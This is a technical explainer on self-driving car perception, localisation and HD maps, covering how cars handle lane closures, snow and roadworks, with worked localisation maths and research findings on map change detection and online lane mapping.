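# How self-driving cars fail when the road changes or someone tampers with what they see

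## How a self-driving car builds its picture of the road

A self-driving car can use sensors and computers to drive with no human at the controls. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system. A robotaxi is a taxi that runs on such a system without a human driver. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began paid rides in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas that November, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026).

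Driver assistance can look much like self-driving from the passenger seat, but a human driver stays responsible while the system steers, brakes or reads signs. Vehicles are usually classified from Level 0 to Level 5 under J3016, a standard from SAE International. Level 2 is driver assistance, while at Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions. The level indicates who is responsible but little about how capable the software is, as Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European regulators, explains at some length. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, and its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) classifies the robotaxi as Level 4. If the supervised car misreads a road, the person in the driver's seat is supposed to catch the mistake, whereas the robotaxi has only its own software and a remote support desk to rely on.

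### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

Suppose a road crew closes the right-hand lane of a three-lane city street at midnight. They set out a slanting row of orange cones, park a truck behind it and go to work. At two in the morning a robotaxi comes down that lane.

A self-driving car's cameras record colour and fine detail. They are the only sensors that can tell a red light from a green one, and the car relies mainly on them to read signs. But a flat image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to infer it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists poor light, bad weather and blocked views among the conditions that degrade a camera's output.

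Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled about 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Millions of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the street. Lidar emits its own light, so it works as well at night as during the day. Heavy rain, fog and snow weaken it. The points also become sparser with distance, so a distant traffic cone may show up as only a handful of them.

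Radar does the same job with radio waves and also measures speed directly. It works in darkness, rain and fog. But its resolution is coarse and plastic reflects radio waves poorly, so on our street radar will give the car more information about the truck than about the cones.

Gupta and Passerone count 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's current vehicles. The company argues that all three types of sensor are worth paying for because they fail in different weather. When something limits a camera's view, the car relies on lidar and radar to keep perceiving the road (Waymo, 2026).

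Combining the three into one estimate of the scene is called sensor fusion. Engineers can merge the raw data, merge intermediate features that a network has extracted, or process each sensor's data separately and merge the results. Merging early uses the data more fully, but Gupta and Passerone warn that a disturbance in one sensor can then spread into the shared estimate before anything has checked it. Separate results are easier to compare, but processing the data separately loses some of the benefit of analyzing it all together.

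### One closed lane, stage by stage

Every company divides the work a little differently, so we will follow our robotaxi through the generic chain of steps that Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues set out in *High-Definition Maps*.

Localisation comes directly after the sensors. It works out the car's exact position and heading, usually by matching sensor data against the prior map, a detailed map made in advance and stored in the car (the industry says high-definition or HD map). Elghazaly and colleagues give the required precision as 10 centimetres. On our street, localisation works perfectly because the kerbs and buildings have not moved since yesterday. But a precise position doesn't show that the rest of the map is current, and here the map still shows a closed lane as open.

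Perception software, mostly learned from examples, turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as cones, trucks and pedestrians, each with a position and a size. It also identifies signals, lane markings and the drivable surface. Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next, so that ten detections of the same cone become a single object with a speed of zero, and detections of a worker walking behind a truck show which direction the worker is moving. Tracking also helps the car keep track of a cone that the detector misses for a frame or two.

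So far the car has detected only a dozen small obstacles. To recognize the lane closure, it must group the cones into a barrier and conclude that the lane behind them is shut. Elghazaly and colleagues treat this as a separate stage, scene understanding, which combines the perception list with the map. We think this is the hardest step in the example, because cones have a standard look but crews improvise how they arrange them to close a lane.

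The prediction system takes the tracked objects and estimates where each will go over the next few seconds. It also uses the lanes stored in the map, because most vehicles follow them. An out-of-date map can therefore spoil the car's forecast of what other drivers will do, as well as its own route. If cones close the right-hand lane but the map still shows it as open, the system may predict that a van in that lane will drive straight through the cones, when a human driver would expect it to move left.

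The planner chooses the car's path and speed from the predictions, the car's position and a route that a separate program has computed on the map. That route may well run down the closed lane. A good planner leaves the route early, slows and merges, but one that treats the cones as unrelated obstacles finds a gap wide enough for a car and drives into the work zone. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. It doesn't use the map, and it follows the path even if the path is wrong.

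In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its vehicles entered active construction zones, as Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported. Waymo halted its freeway service across the United States and filed two safety recalls. A car's path alone does not reveal which stage went wrong. A car can enter a work zone because it missed the cones, because its software never grouped them, or because its planner kept to the original route.

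### What the prior map holds

To map a new area, Waymo staff manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street (Waymo, 2020). The company turns the recordings into a 3D model, adds lane lines, signals and speed limits, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. There is no agreed standard for what such a map must contain. The map makers HERE and TomTom each divide their maps into three layers, while Elghazaly and colleagues use six. The right-hand column below applies the six-layer scheme to our street.

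| Layer | What it holds | On the night of the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 3D base | Dense model of the road, buildings and other structures | Still correct |
| Geometry | Lane centre lines and borders, kerbs, crossings, positions of signs | The paint has not moved, but traffic should no longer follow it |
| Meaning | Speed limits, lane types and directions, which point is a stop sign and which a traffic light | Lacks any temporary speed limit |
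| Connections | Which lane leads into which, and which turns are legal | Wrong: the right-hand lane now leads nowhere |
| Experience | Patterns from earlier drives, such as traffic flow and parking habits | Misleading for this street |
| Live data | Closures, congestion, accidents | Correct only if a person or another car has reported the cones |

The live layer can be updated with a simple phone call. Under Tesla's 2025 plan, an emergency responder calls the company with the coordinates of a closure, and Tesla then keeps its robotaxis at least 1,000 feet away for about an hour, or longer on request.

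A map is useful even though a few cones can make half of it wrong. It covers places the sensors can't measure, such as the road around a corner or behind a bus. It also helps the car interpret what its sensors detect. Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps*, from 2021, describes a Tesla whose driver-assistance software mistook a low yellow moon for a traffic light and kept trying to slow down. With a map of every traffic light, the software could have ruled out the moon. The incident involved an old version of the software and doesn't show how Teslas behave now, but the reasoning for using a map still applies.

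### Designs that lean on the map and designs that do without

Waymo is the best-known defender of maps. In a 2026 account, it calls the map a "prior", meaning an expectation set before any sensor data comes in, and treats it as one more input alongside the sensors. Because the map already records permanent features, the onboard computer can use its processing power on what is new, such as a detour.

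Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis in China, takes a similar approach. Gupta and Passerone list 12 cameras, eight lidars and six radars on its RT6 vehicle, and describe its software as tightly integrated with HD maps. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to carmakers, starts with cameras and adds radar and lidar as a separate subsystem in its more automated products. It gets its map data from customers. By the time of the Axios article, many ordinary cars with Mobileye chips were already sending back data on the roads they drove, so it could update its maps without sending out a mapping fleet.

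Tesla's cars, by contrast, have no lidar, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on eight cameras. Tesla claims the software can drive anywhere without pre-mapped data, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, which notes that mapping a city first can take a competitor months. Instead of using separate stages, Tesla trains one neural network end to end, from sensor input to driving path, to imitate good human driving. Wayve, a London company, also uses end-to-end learning and does not depend on HD maps.

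Waymo objects to pure end-to-end designs because nobody can easily see why they chose a given path. Its own cars have a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also trains its main model end to end, and that model draws high-definition maps as one of its outputs. Unlike a pure end-to-end design, the model also produces explicit representations of objects and lanes along the way, which a checking program can test.

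At a night-time lane closure marked with cones, a car without a stored map has the advantage that no outdated lane data contradicts what its cameras detect. But its network still depends on training data, and if that data included few closures of this sort, the network may handle this one badly, with no map to reveal the mismatch. A car with a stored map can at least detect that cones are standing in a mapped lane, though its software may still interpret the conflict incorrectly.

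### Where the car may drive, and what it does when it cannot go on

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds and conditions in which it is approved to drive. Waymo's domain in California is defined by a statement and a map that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025 and that Waymo attached to a later filing. Tesla's 2025 plan covers public roads of all kinds, day and night, in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds.

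Weather and geography are fairly easy to write into such a document, but cones are not. Our closed lane is on an approved street on a clear night, so the car is inside its domain and has to handle the closure.

A self-driving car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. A Tesla robotaxi with a hardware or connection fault tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. Waymo installs a second computer to bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. How safe a stop is depends a good deal on where the car stops.

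A self-driving car can ask for remote assistance from people who answer its questions or suggest a path, usually without steering it. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes Waymo's staff as answering questions such as whether it is safe to proceed past a construction zone, while the car continues to drive itself. Under Tesla's plan, staff can also move a stopped robotaxi remotely.

### Brittleness, by accident and on purpose

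Engineers call a system brittle when it performs well on average but fails sharply outside familiar conditions. Average performance is therefore a poor guide to how a self-driving car will handle a changed road. A car may drive through ten thousand open lanes without a fault and still have no sound response to a lane that was closed the night before.

Unfamiliar conditions come from either ordinary change or deliberate tampering. Ordinary change includes roadworks, floods, dead traffic lights and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Nobody involved wants the car to fail, and road crews choose orange cones so that drivers will notice them. Someone trying to fool a car, however, can look for the input its software handles worst and keep trying until something works. Mileage statistics provide a fair amount of evidence about how cars handle ordinary change but little about how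 they handle tampering, because very few of those miles involved an adversary.

The basic tool of tampering is the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a learned model misreads it. In a hiding attack, the system misses a real sign or object, and the car may drive into something. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that kept YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018, from detecting the car. In an appearing attack, the system reports a sign or object that is not there, and the car may brake hard with traffic close behind. For example, a printed poster on the road surface led camera-based detectors to report obstacles on an empty road.

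## Finding the car's position on a stored map

Satellite positioning alone cannot keep a car in its lane. In 2010 Levinson and Thrun, in *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*, described a ten-minute drive through dense traffic with a high-end satellite and inertial system. Its position was typically 66 centimetres off to one side, and at worst about 1.5 metres. Matching laser scans to a map made two months earlier cut the typical error to 9 centimetres. (Typical errors here are mostly root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large misses.)

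*Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) limits sideways position error for self-driving trucks to 20 centimetres, based on the widths of a highway lane and a truck. It allows errors of up to 50 centimetres along the road and 0.3 degrees in heading, because larger ones can make the software assign other vehicles to the wrong lanes. The trucks use satellites only to find their initial position, since the signal fails too often on long rural routes.

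### Predict, match, correct

Localisation software updates its estimate of the car's position many times a second. It first predicts the new position and heading from wheel and inertial sensors. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second should be 1.5 metres further on after a tenth of a second, turned by whatever angle the gyroscope measured. Each prediction is slightly wrong and the errors add up, so the software slides and turns the latest lidar scan over the stored map until the two fit, then uses that fit to correct the prediction. It also computes the estimate's uncertainty, which determines how much weight the estimate gets in the next round.

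Engineers write the loop as a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for every pose (position and heading) the car might have:

Predict: b⁻(xₜ) = Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ) · b(xₜ₋₁)

Correct: b(xₜ) = η · P(zₜ | xₜ, m) · b⁻(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the car's pose at time t, b(xₜ) is the probability of that pose, and b⁻(xₜ) is its probability before the new lidar scan. The wheel and inertial sensors measure the car's motion, uₜ. P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ) is the chance that a car which started at xₜ₋₁ and measured that motion is now at xₜ, and the sum runs over all possible earlier poses. The lidar scan is zₜ and the stored map is m. P(zₜ | xₜ, m) is the chance of recording this scan if the car is at xₜ and the map is right. The constant η makes the probabilities add up to one.

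The formula assumes the map, m, is correct and has no term for a wall built last week.

If all the errors follow a bell curve, the correction becomes a weighted average and the method is called a Kalman filter. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the map match puts the car 15 centimetres further left with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The match gets a weight of 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8, so the estimate moves 12 centimetres. If the match had a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, it would get a weight of 0.2 and move the estimate only 3 centimetres. A bad match therefore does the most harm when it is assigned a small standard deviation.

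The uncertainty of a position match is hard to estimate. Cheng and colleagues score 8,000 candidate poses around the prediction and use the spread of those that score well as the uncertainty. Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Error Covariance Estimation for Precise LiDAR Localization*, trained a neural network to predict the uncertainty of each match, which improved accuracy by 2 centimetres.

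### How moved points shift the estimate

To find the best fit, Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*, minimise a sum of squared gaps between scan and map. In slightly simplified notation:

J(T) = J₀(T) + ½ Σⱼ eⱼᵀ Rⱼ⁻¹ eⱼ, where eⱼ = mⱼ − T qⱼ

T is a candidate pose, written as the shift and rotation that place the scan on the map. The j-th lidar point, measured from the car, is qⱼ. It lands on the map at T qⱼ, and eⱼ is the gap between that position and the nearest map point, mⱼ. The matrix Rⱼ describes how noisy the lidar point is in each direction, so eⱼᵀ Rⱼ⁻¹ eⱼ is a squared gap in which noisier directions count for less (the superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row). J₀(T) is a penalty for moving away from the predicted pose. The software pairs every lidar point with its nearest map point, adjusts the pose to reduce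 J, and repeats both steps until the pose settles. If the errors follow a bell curve, the pose with the smallest J is also the most probable pose in the Bayes filter.

Now imagine that a crew has shifted a long row of barriers, so that 30% of the matched points have all moved 0.5 metres sideways. Leave the prediction aside and let s be the error in the car's estimated sideways position. The 70% of points that stayed put have a gap of s, and the others have a gap of s − 0.5. Least squares minimises

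0.7 s² + 0.3 (s − 0.5)²

which is smallest at s = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 metres. The estimate is 15 centimetres off, which uses up three-quarters of the trucks' sideways limit.

Robust matching reduces the influence of points that fit badly. Burnett and colleagues use truncated least squares, which counts each squared gap only up to a ceiling. With the ceiling at a gap of 0.2 metres, the unmoved points fit perfectly at s = 0 and the 30% that moved add 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012 to the total. At s = 0.5, the moved points fit and the others add 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028. The total is lower at s = 0, so the software chooses that value and in effect discards the moved points. But if 70% of the points have moved, the totals swap and the software discards the unmoved points instead.

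| Share of points moved 0.5 m | Error with plain least squares | Error with truncated least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 cm | 0 |
| 30% | 15 cm | 0 |
| 45% | 22.5 cm | 0 |
| 70% | 35 cm | 50 cm |

Once most of the points have moved, the robust method does worse than the plain one. It may also report a small uncertainty, because most of the points line up closely. A good prediction helps for a while, since a search that starts at the right pose and stays close to it may never reach the false fit. The table also assumes that the moved points all moved the same way. Points displaced at random are easier to discard because they don't all fit the same false position. Someone tampering with a road would therefore want to shift the points consistently.

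Levinson and Thrun designed their map to allow for change. They divided the ground into 15-centimetre squares and stored the average brightness of the laser reflections from each, along with its variance. Passing cars raise the variance, so a mismatch in those squares counts for little. Fresh paint is harder to handle, because both the old asphalt and the new line may have a very steady brightness. If the map has a brightness of 40 for a square, the scan has 140 and the combined standard deviation is 5, the penalty is 100² / (2 × 5²) = 200. That one square could make the true position seem almost impossible. Levinson and Thrun therefore set a minimum for the standard deviation. A minimum of 25, for example, would reduce the penalty to 8. They concede that the method can still fail after severe changes in weather or road layout.

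### Errors measured in snow

Falling snow is fairly harmless to lidar positioning. Burnett and colleagues mapped an 8-kilometre route in Toronto in November 2020 and drove it again two months later in a snowstorm, with ice blocking about a quarter of the lidar's view. The lidar system's sideways error was 2.3 centimetres, below its average of 3.2 centimetres over six test drives. Snowflakes are scattered through the air, so the system could discard them as outliers when matching its scans to the map. Radar, which many people expected to do better in snow, had an error of 4.8 centimetres.

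Snow on the ground is harder to handle, because a snowbank raises the surface along a whole stretch of road. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) tested the same lidar method with a map made on a clear day. The sideways error rose from 1.4 centimetres on clear days to 2.5 among snowbanks, and the vertical error from 3.0 to 18.9. When the map was also made among snowbanks, the vertical error was only 5.6 centimetres. The sideways error stayed far below 20 centimetres, so a car with this system could still have kept its lane.

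Deeper snow can cause worse errors. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025) describes a field test in a boreal forest, using routes recorded 4 to 113 days earlier. Near snowbanks, both lidar and radar localisation matched features that did not exist. The paper concludes that localisation should combine several kinds of data, which is reasonable, but lidar and radar do not check each other well if the same snowbank misleads both.

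A car can also match radar data to satellite images, so a company does not have to drive every street to map it. *RadGeoLoc* (2026) found no measurable difference in accuracy between sun and snow over thirteen months on the Toronto route. But the method's errors ranged from 1.8 to 2.7 metres, about half a lane or more. It could help a lost car find the right street, but it is not accurate enough to keep the car in its lane.

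### Errors measured around roadworks

New walls and barriers can cause the kind of shared shift shown in the worked example. *LiDAR Inertial Odometry Aided Robust LiDAR Localization System in Changing City Scenes* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of Baidu's cars in Beijing, where the cars met closed lanes and construction daily. On a 2.6-kilometre route with newly built walls, Baidu's earlier map-matching system was off by as much as 1.67 metres. The researchers added lidar-inertial odometry, which tracks the car's movement by comparing each scan with a small map built from recent scans. A new wall appears in both the scan and the small map, so it helps the system track the car. With this addition, the maximum error fell to 22 centimetres.

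The average error on that route fell only from 8.6 to 6.9 centimetres, so averages alone don't show most of the improvement. On one other route, the maximum error rose slightly. With map matching switched off, odometry drifted by about 0.9 metres for every 100 metres driven, so it can't replace the stored map for long.

Container ports are an extreme case, because much of the scenery moves as cranes load and unload ships. *DuLoc* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines a stored map, made up mainly of the ground, with a live local map. Its reported mean error was 8.3 centimetres across 32 vehicles and 2,856 hours of operation. On three test drives, its mean error ranged from 16 to 27 centimetres, compared with 69 to 208 metres for a method that relied on the stored map and 0.9 to 3.9 metres for FAST-LIO2, which uses only live data. *ROLL* (2022) describes a related design that switches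 to a temporary map when matching to the stored one becomes unreliable.

For resurfaced roads, the best evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues. Their trucks carry one map of shapes, divided into 0.8-metre cubes, and another of surface brightness, divided into 12.5-centimetre squares. Most changes make only one map out of date. New lane markings affect the brightness map, while mowing the verge can affect the shape map by lowering the measured ground by a metre.

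Cheng and colleagues tried three systems on nine stretches of Texas highway with roadworks. A system failed a stretch if its error exceeded the accuracy limits. Baidu's open-source Apollo, which relies mainly on brightness, failed on four. Autoware, another open-source system, which relies on shape, failed on one. Cheng and colleagues' own system passed all nine, along with fourteen other stretches where mowing had changed the terrain or trucks blocked the lidar's view. Because they built that system and picked the test stretches, its perfect score probably overstates its reliability. They also leave out cases in which shape and surface change together, which they consider rare because they update their maps daily. But on a fully rebuilt road, most of the points will have moved.

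Some roads have too few landmarks even when nothing has changed. In *Boreas Road Trip*, lidar localisation failed on all eight drives through a tunnel and all four on a highway route called Skyway, with errors of 3 metres or more. A smooth wall looks almost the same a few metres further along, so moving the estimated position along the road barely changes the sum of squared gaps between the scan and the map. On farm roads the error was 3.7 centimetres sideways but 40 centimetres lengthwise. The researchers deliberately kept settings tuned for suburban and industrial streets, and better tuning might reduce the errors on some of these drives.

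### The map as a source of rules

Once the car has estimated its position, it uses the map for rules as well as landmarks. The planner normally keeps to the stored lanes, and perception can look for a traffic light in the small part of the camera image where the map places one. Elghazaly and colleagues call the map a "virtual sensor" that would not fail if it were kept accurate and current. That condition is hard to meet, and the car can follow the wrong rule if a map entry is outdated or missing, or if its position estimate is wrong.

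An outdated map entry records something that used to be true, such as an open lane that cones now close. *Robocars driving when the map is wrong*, a 2014 blog post, argued that this matters less than people fear because a car can detect and avoid cones that aren't on the map, and then only has to work out where to go instead. The post guessed that a car would end up stopped in its lane at only one construction zone in 200 million, but it assumed that software would easily notice when lanes had changed. The Waymo cars that drove into active freeway construction zones in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

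A car that has its position wrong looks up the wrong part of even a perfect map. A heading error of just 0.3 degrees misplaces a lane line by 26 centimetres at 50 metres and by 52 centimetres at 100 metres. *D2HDMap* (2026), a method for drawing lanes from live data with help from a stored map, therefore trains its software with random errors in both position and heading. It applies the same errors when the software saves the lanes it has drawn, because a car with the wrong position also puts lanes in the wrong place on any map it makes.

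An outdated map entry usually causes a mismatch with the sensor data in one place, while an error in the car's estimated position shifts every entry together, so the two are normally easy to tell apart. But if a crew repaints every line half a metre to the left, the software cannot tell from the lane markings alone whether the paint has moved or the position estimate is off. It also needs to check kerbs, buildings or other landmarks.

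A missing entry is harder to notice, because sensors constantly detect things that are not on the map, such as other cars and pedestrians. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator as recall 24E-049, such a crash required four conditions at once:

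- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests that it estimates how much harm a collision would do. The car had therefore detected the pole but misjudged it. By Waymo's account, either a hard edge in the map or a higher score would have prevented the crash. The four conditions probably occur together more often in alleys, where there may be no kerb to map and poles can stand right beside the driving surface.

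The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and similar permanent objects, and added hard road edges near them to the map. By 6 June every affected car had both updates. The new edges help only at poles that Waymo has mapped, so at any other pole the car depends on the software change.

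## Detecting out-of-date maps and drawing new ones while driving

Map change detection checks whether a car's stored map still matches what its sensors detect, so that the company can correct the map when a street has changed. A car can also use online mapping, which draws lanes and road edges from live sensor data, to replace or repair the stored map.

### How often streets change

*Trust, but Verify* (2021) introduced the first public dataset of real map changes. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving in six US cities by the fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company. The dataset had 1,000 recordings, each 30 to 90 seconds long, and 200 of them showed a car passing a real change while still using the old map. They counted only lasting changes to lane markings and crosswalks, and left temporary closures, which are far more common in cities, to the software that detects cones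 and barriers.

To measure how often streets change, the study divided each city into square tiles 30 metres wide and looked at the tiles the fleet had visited at least five times in five months. The right-hand column below applies the resulting rates to a 10-kilometre route, which crosses about 333 tiles.

| City | Tiles changed per 1,000 in five months | Changed tiles expected on a 10 km route |
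|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Austin | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Pittsburgh's streets changed about ten times as often as Palo Alto's. The changes also come in clusters, because crews often repaint tens or hundreds of metres of a lane at a time.

Lambert and Hays put the chance that a tile has changed on any single visit at 0.0055%, or about one in 18,000, which is one changed tile every 540 kilometres. This is much lower than the rates in the table because a fleet visits the same tile many times, and most of those visits come before the change or, presumably, after someone has corrected the map. They calculated that at this rate, all the drivers in the United States together would meet a changed tile 9.5 billion times a year. That is an upper bound, since it assumes that motorways change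 as often as city streets.

### Why most alarms are false

To detect changes, Lambert and Hays drew the stored map as a picture from the front camera's viewpoint. They laid it over the camera image, added another network's labels for road and paint, and trained a neural network to classify the result as a match or a mismatch. Lidar helped them leave out map lines behind other vehicles, since a crosswalk hidden by a bus would otherwise look much like one that a crew had removed.

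Real changes were too rare to train on, so the researchers altered correct maps in six ways: deleting a lane line, changing a line's colour, switching a line between dashed and solid, adding a cycle lane, adding a crosswalk, or deleting a crosswalk. They kept the real changes for testing.

Lambert and Hays's main front-view model caught 67% of changed scenes and correctly recognized 78% of unchanged ones. The average of the two, called mean accuracy, was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. A variant trained with the map or the labels blanked out at random reached 73%. On synthetic changes, the main model had scored 84%. Lambert and Hays describe the drop from synthetic to real changes as 10 to 20 points, but it was 24 for the version that used a view from above. They concluded that the models were not yet accurate enough to use in a car.

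Some of that accuracy may come from the map rather than the camera images. A network that received only the map still scored between 53% and 58%. It had learned to flag lopsided layouts, such as a junction with a crosswalk on only one side, because cities often correct them.

An accuracy of 72% sounds like a reasonable start, but real changes are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. Suppose a car runs the main model on a 10-kilometre trip and gets one verdict for each of the 333 tiles:

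False alarms: 333 × 0.22 ≈ 73

Real changes caught: 333 × 0.000055 × 0.67 ≈ 0.012

About one alarm in 6,000 is real. The car would catch about one change every 80 such trips, and if it stopped at every alarm, it would make 73 needless stops per trip. For even half of its alarms to be real, the model would have to label 99.996% of unchanged tiles as unchanged, instead of 78%.

The calculation makes several simplifications. Lambert and Hays measured accuracy per frame, and a car records many frames in each tile, so a system that raised an alarm at any suspicious frame would do worse. Their unchanged test frames came largely from drives that also included a change, and ordinary streets may be easier or harder to judge. The 0.0055% is an average across cities. It excludes temporary closures, so some of the "false" alarms might be detecting a real closure, such as a row of cones. But correcting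 for these simplifications would have to change the result enormously to make a single alarm trustworthy.

The solution is to combine many weak verdicts. If a tile has produced *a* alarms and *b* passes, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it has changed:

odds = (1 / 18,000) × (0.67 / 0.22)ᵃ × (0.33 / 0.78)ᵇ

Each alarm roughly triples the odds that a tile has changed, and each look without an alarm cuts them by more than half. Nine alarms in a row would make a change slightly more likely than not. But the model misses a third of real changes, so it would typically take about 21 looks at a changed tile to reach even odds.

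The formula assumes that the looks are independent. Consecutive frames from one car are not, because they contain the same shadows and the same parked lorry, so 21 frames from one drive provide much less evidence than 21 separate visits. Looks from cars that pass at different hours and in different weather are closer to independent, but they can still all contain the same error, for example if the model misclassifies a stretch of worn paint every time.

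### Drawing the lanes from live data

A car that could draw an accurate map as it drove would not need to check a stored one. Most online mapping software first uses a neural network to turn each camera image into features, lists of numbers that describe what each patch of the image contains. It then transfers the features to a bird's-eye view, a grid of ground squares centred on the car, and a decoder turns the grid into lines. Each line is a string of points, often 20, labelled with a type such as lane divider, road edge or crosswalk.

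The transfer to the grid is difficult because the software has to infer distances, and even a slight slope can cause large errors. If a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, a pixel that points 2 degrees below the horizontal shows a spot 1.5 / tan 2° = 43 metres away. If the road climbs by just 1 degree, the same pixel shows a spot 29 metres away, and if the road falls by 1 degree, the spot is 86 metres away. The simplest method assumes flat ground. Some other methods learn which parts of the images to look up for each ground square. Others estimate how likely each distance is for a pixel and spread the pixel's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities.

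Researchers score the result by measuring how far each drawn line lies from the true one. A line counts as correct if the gap is below a threshold, and the test is usually repeated at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The final score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses lines or draws ones that don't exist.

By 2023 the best camera model in one comparison scored above 70 on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. But *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that the usual test mostly measured memorisation. About 85% of the test samples came from within 5 metres of a place in the training data, so a model could recognise the buildings and reproduce the lanes it had learned there. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six US cities, the figure was 42%.

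The researchers divided both datasets again so that the training and test sets no longer shared streets, then retrained the models. The table shows the scores of MapTRv2, the camera model that had scored above 70.

| Where the test streets were | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed in with the training streets | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Separate streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Separate districts or cities | 21.4 | 45.5 |

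Adding lidar did not prevent the drop. With both sensors, MapTRv2 fell from 65.8 to 20.1 on the nuScenes test streets.

Two other findings support the memory explanation. An earlier model, MapTR, correctly drew a road edge that no camera could see and a lane divider on the far side of trucks and barriers, although it used only camera data from a single moment. When it was trained on streets separate from the test streets, it drew neither. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original test, but by at most 0.7 points when the training and test streets were separate.

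These results complicate the case for driving without a stored map. A network trained on a city's streets can store a rough map of them in its weights. That map goes out of date like any other, and engineers can't easily inspect it or correct a single lane. Training on more streets should help, and the smaller drop on Argoverse 2 fits this. Commercial systems train on far more data than either public dataset contains, so their scores on new streets may be much better than these.

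A new place can also mean a new vehicle with different cameras. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested a mapping model on a golf cart at the University of California, San Diego. After training on nuScenes, the model scored 48.8 on that dataset but only 13.0 on campus. Adding campus data to its training raised the campus score to 56.9. But the campus scenes came from only about 3.3 kilometres of road, and the team split them randomly between training and testing, so some of the gain probably again comes from the model memorising roads it saw in training.

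### Using the old map as a hint

Even an outdated map is mostly right, so many recent models take it as an extra input and are trained to correct it. The software converts each stored line into numbers that the decoder can use. The decoder can then treat the old lines as first guesses and adjust them to fit the camera data, or use them as a separate source of information while drawing new lines. Researchers disagree about which works better. Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, used the old lines as first guesses because the other design failed basic training checks. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, found that keeping the old lines separate was more flexible when a road had changed a lot.

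A model given an old map may copy it. The map is nearly always right during training, so the model can be accurate while making little use of the cameras. Engineers try to prevent this by deliberately adding errors to the training maps. They delete, duplicate or shift lines, label them as the wrong type, or warp the whole map.

Bateman and colleagues work at Nuro, a self-driving company that has several years of its own old maps. They gave their models maps from 2020 and tested them on 1,240 scenes from the second half of 2023, all on streets that had changed in between. The test areas were separate from the training areas. A model trained on undamaged maps learned to copy the map it was given and ignore the sensors. It still scored 82.4 out of 100, because most lines in a changed scene are where they used to be. The best model trained on damaged maps scored only about four points higher,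 at 86.5, compared with 99.4 on lightly damaged maps like those used in training.

The models handled small changes well, such as a moved kerb or a new driveway, but when a median or a new road had been added, they mostly redrew the old layout. A high average score can therefore hide failures at the junctions where the old map is most dangerous. Damaging the training maps more heavily did not help. When the researchers deleted 80% of the lines from those maps, the score on real changes fell to 60.7, well below that of the model that just copied the old map.

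Wild and colleagues built their dataset to measure this problem directly. They started with the recordings from *Trust, but Verify* and edited the correct maps by hand to create plausible old versions for training. For testing, they used real outdated maps and drew the correct new ones themselves. They labelled each changed line as inserted, deleted, reshaped or repainted so they could score changed and unchanged lines separately.

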